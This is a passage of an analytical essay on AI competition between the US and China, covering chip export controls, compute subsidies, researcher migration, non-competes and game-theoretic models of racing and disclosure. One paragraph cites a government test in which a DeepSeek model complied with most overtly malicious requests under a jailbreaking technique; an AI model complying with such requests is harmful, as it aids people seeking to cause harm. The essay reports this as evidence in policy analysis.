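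In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that the conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

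### China's limits on American chips

A Chinese company also needed its own government's permission. In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told some firms that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. They were also considering requiring buyers of Nvidia chips to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips as well. By May the US had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but the buyers had pulled back following guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

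Beijing wanted customers for its own chip industry. It also reportedly feared that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through US territory for Washington to collect the 25% it had set as a condition of the sales.

In July, a US official told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China began to let some in under its own case-by-case import licences. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

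On paper, the American approvals were generous. Records released by a congressional committee in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent was approved for 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed the company as linked to China's military. Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

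The number that reached working data centres is much less clear. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales under these licences in the quarter that ended in October. If all of that revenue came from the 600,000 chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is wrong.

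Nvidia itself then stopped the trade. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a board inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. China had provided about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, so the lost revenue was small compared with the political risk of continuing.

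### The position in December 2026

The November rule on rented computing is now the most important US control on Chinese developers. It applies once a data centre provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any serious attempt to train a frontier model.

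Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add together the computing power of data centres linked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a training run among small sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The bureau also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited the rentals. National Law Review says this surprised the industry, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

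The rule also requires foreign foundries to get a licence for chips above a certain performance that Chinese firms design and pay them to make. Samsung and TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already issued guidance telling exporters to seek licences for sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

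The rule affected developers within days. Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Chinese companies were already exploring ways to rent computing power in Europe and the United States through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

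### What the controls have changed

China has received an estimated less than a tenth of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, but it is unclear how much of this is due to US export controls, because Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Alibaba's entire capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 was $7.6 billion, about 7% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in over roughly the same period. Chinese developers have also struggled to make a profit. American firms would almost certainly have bought far more chips than Chinese firms even without the controls.

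The controls nevertheless seem to keep Chinese companies from buying nearly as many chips as they want. Alibaba applied for 950,000 chips of an older generation. It may have asked for more than it needed because it expected rationing, but it probably would not have applied if domestic chips were good enough. Companies also accepted the expense and legal risk of renting computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas rentals would make up 24% of China's total compute by the end of 2026 and, without new rules, 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

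If Chinese developers lost all their rentals under the November rule and replaced none, that estimate implies they would have roughly 76% of their previous compute. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, their research would slow by about 13%. The loss at the frontier could be larger, because the top Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia hardware for the most demanding stages of training, and much of the best Nvidia hardware they use is abroad.

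China's own chip production can't fill the gap soon. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), an essay arguing for tighter export controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster. Huawei's suppliers lack EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale, even though China began funding its chip industry years before the controls.

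Smuggling makes every estimate of China's compute less certain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips from June 2024, but the purchases do not prove that the chips went to China. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times say that China has several large clusters of smuggled chips, but that these fall far short of what training requires.

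The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chip counts. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Ahmed's later report of up to nine months falls inside that range, as does Anthropic's "at least several months". None of these figures shows what the gap would have been without controls. The first rule came out a few weeks before ChatGPT, so there is almost no earlier period of competition between large language models to use for comparison.

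Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stayed close by renting and smuggling chips and by distilling American models, and that closing these routes would widen the gap. This may be right, but it is hard to test from the gap alone, because a small gap is taken as evidence of loopholes and a large one as evidence that the controls work. The November rule offers a better test. If it stays in force and Chinese models are still seven months behind at the end of 2027, additional compute probably matters less than Anthropic believes, unless developers found new ways to get it. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 matches its American rivals, that would be evidence that China's domestic chip supply is good enough for frontier training, though perhaps only for one or two developers at a time.

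### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million of computing time, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Its engineers put considerable effort into working around the H800's slow links between chips, which were slow only because of the 2022 rule, so the restriction clearly influenced what they worked on.

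It is doubtful that the shortage of chips made these developers more efficient overall. American developers also look for ways to get the same result with less compute, because doing so saves them a great deal of money. Finding better methods takes experiments that use chips, so a developer with few chips has fewer chances to find them, even though it has a stronger motive to economise. Anthropic likewise describes algorithmic progress as a product of compute that can't replace it.

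The H800 is also a poor example of scarcity. It had nearly all the processing power of the chip sold to Americans, so V3 is weak evidence of how a developer would do with chips that are worse in every respect. Chinese executives mostly describe the shortage as a handicap. One told an interviewer that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Scarcity most likely pushed research towards models that are cheap to train and run, and had a smaller and possibly negative effect on its pace.

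### Would a longer lead make developers more careful?

Anthropic also makes a safety argument for controls. If Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to impose rules that might make them lose the race. A large American lead would relieve this pressure and give Washington more leverage in safety talks with Beijing. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with the developers these policies would hold back, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to reject it.

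In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leading team is more careful the further it is ahead of the second team. For Anthropic, that second team is OpenAI or Google. Even if China fell two years behind, each American developer would still have domestic rivals close behind it. In Gan's first model, three laboratories race at full speed with no foreign competitor.

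A national lead can therefore give developers time to be cautious, but it doesn't ensure that they will be. The government, or the companies acting together, would have to use that time, for instance by setting a common limit on the pace of development. A lead would at least make such a limit easier to defend. Critics of the June directive against Anthropic, for example, would have had a weaker case if Chinese developers had needed two years to catch up.

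A developer that has fallen behind may also become less careful, and unlike the losing teams in that model, real laggards release their AI. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic presents this record as a reason to keep Chinese developers behind, but being behind could partly explain the record, since safety work competes for the same scarce chips. The evidence fits both explanations, because nobody has observed the same laboratories with a smaller gap.

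How long a lead lasts is a separate problem, which Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models for two countries. The follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and what it picks up from the leader:

monthly progress = own research + δ × gap,

where δ is the share of the gap that closes each month through the spread of the leader's methods. In his scenario the follower starts six months behind, δ is about 10.6%, and this diffusion initially provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stopped and the follower kept its initial pace, it would catch up in less than eight months. It actually takes 12, because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

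If 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, chip controls would delay it only slightly. In Gan's equations, halving the follower's compute from the start reduces its own research by about 30% and leaves diffusion unchanged, so the catch-up time rises only from 12 months to just under 14. Compute matters more when the follower relies on its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader, also six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. The 81% follows from targets Gan took from the AI Futures Project, not from measurement, and a lower share would make chip controls more effective.

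He then considers a pause in which both countries stop advancing their models while compute keeps growing. As in his first model, compute doubles every six months, which is enough to double research capacity every year. After two years a follower that secretly resumed work would have four times its original research capacity. Its models would be as far behind as before, but it would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

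As the catch-up time falls during the pause, the leader has less time to discover a breach and respond, so it needs closer monitoring to deter one. After 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring allows the pause to last 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

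These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The mechanism is more general, since any lead measured in months of catching up shrinks as the other side accumulates chips. This suggests that a government that gains time through chip controls should use it early. How the leader uses the time also matters. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk that applies only to the leader lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the world's, because it delays the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and has very capable models but less safety knowledge.

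### Supply at home

Governments can also increase the supply of computing power. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives academics free computing time, much of it donated by companies. The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. That same year, the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund.

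Apart from the European plans, these schemes are too small to change who leads. Isambard-AI has about one fourteenth as many processors as the US government approved for Alibaba alone. The schemes may have more influence on the direction of research, because academics can use them for work that companies neglect, such as independent tests of safety methods. This depends on who gets the computing time. If most of it goes to start-ups that build ordinary products, public money will mainly fund more competition.

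Subsidies for chip factories take years to have any effect. They eventually make supply more secure and probably cheaper, which speeds up every developer that can buy from the factory. Electricity can be a tighter limit than chips, since a data centre can't run until the grid can power it. The United Kingdom offers faster planning and power connections in designated AI growth zones. A government could reserve this treatment for developers that accept safety audits, and developers could still refuse and wait in the ordinary queue.

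Suppliers make similar choices when they have more orders than chips. Nvidia can help a new cloud company grow by filling its order first, and Google can keep its chips for its own models or rent them to Anthropic, a direct competitor. American export rules also limit these choices. The January 2026 policy allowed sales to China only if they did not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Suppliers' decisions affect who can train the next model, but buyers outside the negotiations seldom learn how those decisions were made.

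Whether cheaper compute makes AI more dangerous depends on how developers use it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), where competing developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the probability of a disaster. They calculated numerically how much each developer would spend on both, given its rivals' spending, at different compute prices.

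When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes everyone safer only if performance responds more strongly to spending than safety does. Suppose that halving the compute a developer can afford reduces performance by 40% and safety by 10%. Expensive compute then leaves a weaker system with most of its precautions intact. If the percentages are reversed, the high price mainly reduces precautions, and subsidizing compute for all developers would be safer. Nobody has measured these responses well for frontier models, so it is unknown whether a higher price would increase or reduce safety.

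A large enough subsidy for one developer, by contrast, can make the probability of a disaster as low as the government likes, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety without risking its position. This is Anthropic's argument about national leads applied to a single company. Both arguments are weaker if rivals that fall behind can still cause harm. The subsidy would also give one company enormous power.

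Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more productive developer is often better than helping its rival. They also found that helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than the others usually reduces the danger, but helping one that is only somewhat more concerned often increases it. A plausible reason is that the subsidy brings the developers closer together or provokes the others to spend more on performance, and the favoured developer isn't careful enough to make up for that. A government would therefore need to know how much the developers differ in their concern for safety before choosing one to support, and each developer has a reason to exaggerate its concern.

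## The movement of researchers and engineers

Chips are of little use to a developer without people who know how to train models on them. When a researcher changes employer, the new employer can run more research projects and the old one fewer, which changes their relative positions. The researcher also brings knowledge of how the old employer works, such as which training methods it tried and abandoned. The old employer keeps that knowledge too, so sharing it narrows the gap between the two firms. This can change the pace of the race, because a follower can skip experiments it knows have failed, and a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Published models and papers also reveal methods, but a researcher who moves also knows what the old employer chose not to publish.

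### Where leading researchers train and work

Most data on AI researchers come from NeurIPS, a large and selective annual conference. Sheehan helped the Paulson Institute sample 175 papers with 675 authors from the 2019 conference, and the institute repeated the study for 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The studies count the country where a person earned their first degree as their country of origin.

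| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a first degree from there | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The number of Chinese-trained researchers working abroad almost certainly grew between 2019 and 2025, so these figures don't mean that Chinese researchers are abandoning the West. Multiplying the first row by the share who left shows that those working abroad fell from about 19% of all authors to 16%, but the conference accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025. The number who stayed in China grew much faster. The Economist also warns that the conference may overrepresent China, where promotion often depends on such papers, while many leading American researchers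 work in laboratories that publish little.

The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and studied or worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The study classified employers by headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working for an American institution. The ten who joined Chinese institutions included some very influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

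An update that Johnston and Zegart published through the Hoover Institution in June 2026 seems to point the other way. They traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart interpret this as an American failure to retain talent, but a sample of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers will naturally include many who live in China. Unlike Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, it can't show what share of all Chinese researchers leave the United States.

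The DeepSeek study is evidence that China can train its own frontier researchers. American visa policy has little influence over someone who never planned to leave China. However, only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had recorded careers entirely in China, so foreign experience may still matter for top researchers.

### Visas and fees

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers in the United States. Fees had usually been $2,000 to $5,000. The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

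On 8 June 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the fee was a tax the president had no authority to impose, as Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration appeals ruling against $100K H-1B visa fee* reports. Trump extended the order in September anyway, and a second judge, in California, blocked it at the end of that month. Officials then began approving some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*. The government has appealed both rulings, and Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports that it will collect the fee if it wins.

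The White House says the $100,000 fee on H-1B visas worked. According to figures quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026), registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%, and requests to process visas at consulates abroad fell by nearly 97%. These figures are weak evidence of the fee's effect on AI research. Outsourcing firms hire many programmers at moderate salaries, so $100,000 can exceed a year's pay. For a frontier developer, which may pay a senior researcher millions, it is a minor expense. The fee probably does more to stop universities and small start-ups from hiring abroad, which would strengthen the richest laboratories.

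Two newer measures would affect AI more directly because they apply to students, and many foreign researchers first come to the United States to study. In August 2026, the administration proposed a $103,265 fee that would also apply to first-time applicants already in the country. A rule announced in July limits student visas to four years (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). American doctorates often take longer than that, so many students would have to apply again before finishing.

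China's K visa, in force since 1 October 2025, makes entry easier for young science and technology workers by letting them come without an employer's sponsorship, according to TRT World's *China rolls out K-visa targeting global talents as Trump tightens H‑1B access* (2025). Early evidence of its effect is mainly expressions of interest. An immigration adviser quoted in Fast Company's *China's K-visa aims to poach foreign tech workers from the U.S.* said that many skilled workers in India and Southeast Asia had asked about it. Young Chinese people, who already face high unemployment, worried about the competition. Language is presumably another obstacle for foreigners, though not for Chinese citizens returning from abroad, who don't need the visa.

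### Recruitment, suspicion and exit bans

Chinese recruitment programmes target researchers returning from abroad. The Economist reports that one, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. It is unclear how much of this rise the programmes caused, because China's AI industry also began to offer much better jobs during those years.

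An older programme for young scientists in all fields provides stronger evidence. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) found that the programme attracted very good researchers but mostly failed to attract the best. Those who returned led more published research than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams. If the same holds for AI, a recruitment programme can increase what a researcher produces as well as change where they work.

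American suspicion of Chinese researchers may have helped China's recruiters. In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it charged many academics. Many of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. Universities have also become more cautious. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

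*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of these tensions on students. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. This matches the NeurIPS data, in which the United States retains people well but attracts a smaller share of new ones.

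China also tries to stop people and knowledge from leaving. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits can keep an employer's methods in the country. But they also give ambitious researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be stopped, and may discourage those abroad from returning. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger.

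### How firms compete for staff

Firms can move researchers faster than visa policy can. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their staff for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta built a prominent team within weeks, but at least two recruits soon went back to OpenAI. Training a new researcher takes years, so high pay can redistribute talent without adding to it. In the short run, the richest firms gain capacity mainly by drawing staff from universities, start-ups and one another.

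A large company can also hire most of a start-up's team and pay to license its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, and Google did it with Character.AI that August. The large company gets a team that already works well together and keeps what it has learned, and it may avoid a long merger review. The start-up usually survives but stops competing seriously at the frontier. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but allowed it because it found no serious harm to competition. Regulators who want to preserve independent developers can therefore treat mass hiring as a takeover, at least in Britain.

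Employers have two main ways to delay a move to a competitor. A non-compete clause forbids someone who leaves from joining a competitor for a set period. Paid leave before the move, known in Britain as gardening leave, has a similar effect but costs the employer a salary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, who were paid during that time. AI changes so quickly that much of a researcher's knowledge can go out of date in a year.

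California has refused to enforce non-competes against employees since 1872, so an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can quit and join Anthropic the following week. The old employer can still sue if the researcher takes trade secrets, but copying a file is much easier to prove than remembering which experiments failed. Many other American states enforce reasonable non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the ban and the commission abandoned its appeal in 2025.

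Michigan began enforcing non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that when Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11% and pay for new hires by 4%.

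Freer movement also seems to help innovation. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) estimates that a typical increase in enforceability reduces patenting by 16 to 19% over ten years. Employers have less reason to train staff who may soon leave, but the study suggests that the benefits of movement outweigh this drawback. Frontier developers patent only a small part of what they learn, so the percentages may not apply to them.

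Most of this literature treats faster innovation as good, but someone who thinks frontier AI is advancing too quickly could use the same results to argue for enforcing non-competes. Enforcement would slow the spread of methods between laboratories and prolong the leader's advantage. It would also slow the spread of safety methods and make it harder for a researcher to resign over an employer's carelessness. A narrower rule could exempt people who leave to work on safety, although laboratories would probably dispute who qualified.

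### When restrictions help a rival

The best-known warning against driving scientists away is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials accused him of being a communist, held him under partial house arrest for five years and let him go to China in 1955, where he led the country's missile programme. His case shows how much one person can matter, though not how often restrictions backfire.

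More systematic evidence suggests that people often go to countries other than the main rival. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese students who avoided or left the United States became more likely to move to other English-speaking countries. Such a restriction weakens the United States without strengthening China by the same amount. If those students later return to China, the eventual effect could be worse than the early figures suggest.

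Firms can also move the job instead of the worker. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2023) found that multinational companies responded to tighter H-1B limits by hiring more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. They hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they were refused, and the most international firms hired about 0.9. The Korea Times reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been expanding in India as American visa rules have tightened. In such cases, the firm keeps most of the research capacity, but the host country gains experienced engineers who may later join or found a local competitor.

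Non-competes can have the same effect within a country. In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's switch to enforcing non-competes drove inventors to states that didn't enforce them, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to leave.

### Whether AI is replacing the researchers

All these measures assume that skilled people are scarce. If AI can do a growing share of the work, a developer can replace some of those people with compute. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's research depends on its compute, not on how many people it employs.

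It is hard to measure how far this has gone. In early 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up study pointed towards a speed-up, but that it couldn't measure the size reliably, partly because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful. However, writing software is only part of research, which also requires choosing experiments and waiting for chips to run them.

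DeepSeek's papers offer a rough sign that people still mattered in 2026. Johnston and Zegart's list of contributors grew from 223 in April 2025 to 356 in June 2026 as they added two new papers, even though they had made their criteria stricter. DeepSeek was evidently still bringing many new people into its research. But the list is cumulative and includes people who may have left, so it doesn't show whether each project needed more or fewer staff than before.

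If automation continues, the labour a researcher brings to a new employer would matter less, while their knowledge of which experiments are worth running could matter more, because one person could direct many AI systems at once. A firm might then care less about how many people it employs and more about losing a few who know its methods. The change would also favour countries with plenty of chips. China's growing share of researchers would be less of an advantage if American developers could make up the difference with compute that Chinese developers can't buy.

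## What competitors know and believe about each other

Developers try to find out how far their rivals have got, and what they learn could make them either hurry or relax. A firm that learns it is two years ahead has time for another month of testing, but it may feel pressed to skip that month if its closest rival is only a week behind. A government that published every developer's progress to slow a race could therefore speed it up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities usually made disaster more likely.

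A developer can learn how capable or careful its rival is, or how dangerous the technology is. Learning that a rival is careful probably makes a developer more careful too, since the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy their rival's last move. Evidence of danger gives all developers a reason to slow down, if they believe it. The effect of learning about a rival's capability is harder to judge, and two recent models appear to give opposite results.

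### When capability is uncertain

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from the model of Armstrong and colleagues and add luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. But the better performer no longer always wins. The first state wins with probability

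e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss. At m = 1 a performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and at m = 6 the same lead gives 95%. When m is very large, luck disappears and the original model returns.

States take the fewest risks when they don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. Real developers know roughly how capable they are, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public. Making them public leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but to abandon precautions to get in front if it reveals that they are nearly level. In the paper's main example, where the maximum capability µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous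 when m is above 6.

Increasing the role of luck changes competitors' behaviour faster when they know each other's capabilities. Two states that know they are equally capable take fewer precautions because a small gain in performance could decide the race. If luck matters more, that gain is worth less, and both quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and take risks. The gap between winner and loser is then usually wide enough that a little more luck barely changes either state's chances of winning or its behaviour.

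A race at m = 6 is so decisive that a state multiplies its odds of winning by about 400 if it drops from complete safety to none. In Gan's scenario for AI laboratories, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a laboratory would need a lead of nearly seven years to multiply them by 400. If frontier AI resembles Gan's scenario, publishing capabilities should make it safer. The comparison is rough because the turning point depends on µ and enmity, and Gan chose his number to fit an assumed level of research spending.

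Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily and kept its work secret. If the last steps towards a powerful AI system became equally clear, disclosures that had calmed competitors could become dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can raise the risk by itself, because it convinces competitors that a small lead will decide the race.

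If the loser can also cause a disaster in the model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, whatever the states know about capabilities. If enmity is complete and both states' precautions matter equally, states that know nothing about capabilities choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because each state bears all the lost speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

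Two historical cases show the effects of secrecy and publicity between close rivals. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the United States was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower, who had given his satellite programme low priority, sped it up. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, built six bombs and never set off a race with its rivals. The researchers selected these cases to illustrate the model, so neither case tests it.

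### When rivals can respond

In that model each state decides once and can't react to what it sees afterwards. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms are pacing when they limit their development to the speed at which the threshold rises.

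Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α.

Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 4% a month and lowers its rival's by 2%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 1% and 2% a month.

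If the hazard is below 1%, both firms would rather race together than pace together, because racing gives each an extra 1% of profit growth a month, which more than makes up for the danger. Neither will pace for long. If the hazard is above 2%, permanent racing breaks down, because a firm slightly ahead sets the level of danger by itself and gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 1% and 2%, either racing or pacing can last, because a firm will pace if it expects its rival to match it and race otherwise.

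Fudenberg and Koh prove that a low hazard forces firms to race when they respond only to their current positions. If firms can also respond to the whole history of the race, a low hazard still forces them to race if they discount future profits heavily enough.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so firms will pace at hazards that would otherwise have made them race. But they have to start pacing early enough. If their models are already far beyond the safety threshold, waiting for it to catch up costs too much, and even firms willing to pace will keep racing. The firms in the model also count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, so they may race at a hazard that the public would not accept.

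### The months before release

A developer can use a new model internally for months before rivals see it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and release, during which a firm that has promised to pace can secretly race. Its rival starts racing as soon as the faster models are released, but can't catch up. If pacing means developing at half of full speed, a six-month lag lets the cheating firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

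Whatever the lag, firms won't pace if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and can pace if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 3% a month, the model's equations give a maximum lag of about five months at a hazard of 1.1% a month, and about 31 months at a hazard of 1.5%. Prompt disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make waiting worthwhile.

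A shorter lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the laboratories could shorten the lag. Their analysis may understate the benefit, since they assume that an AI model creates no danger until its developer releases it.

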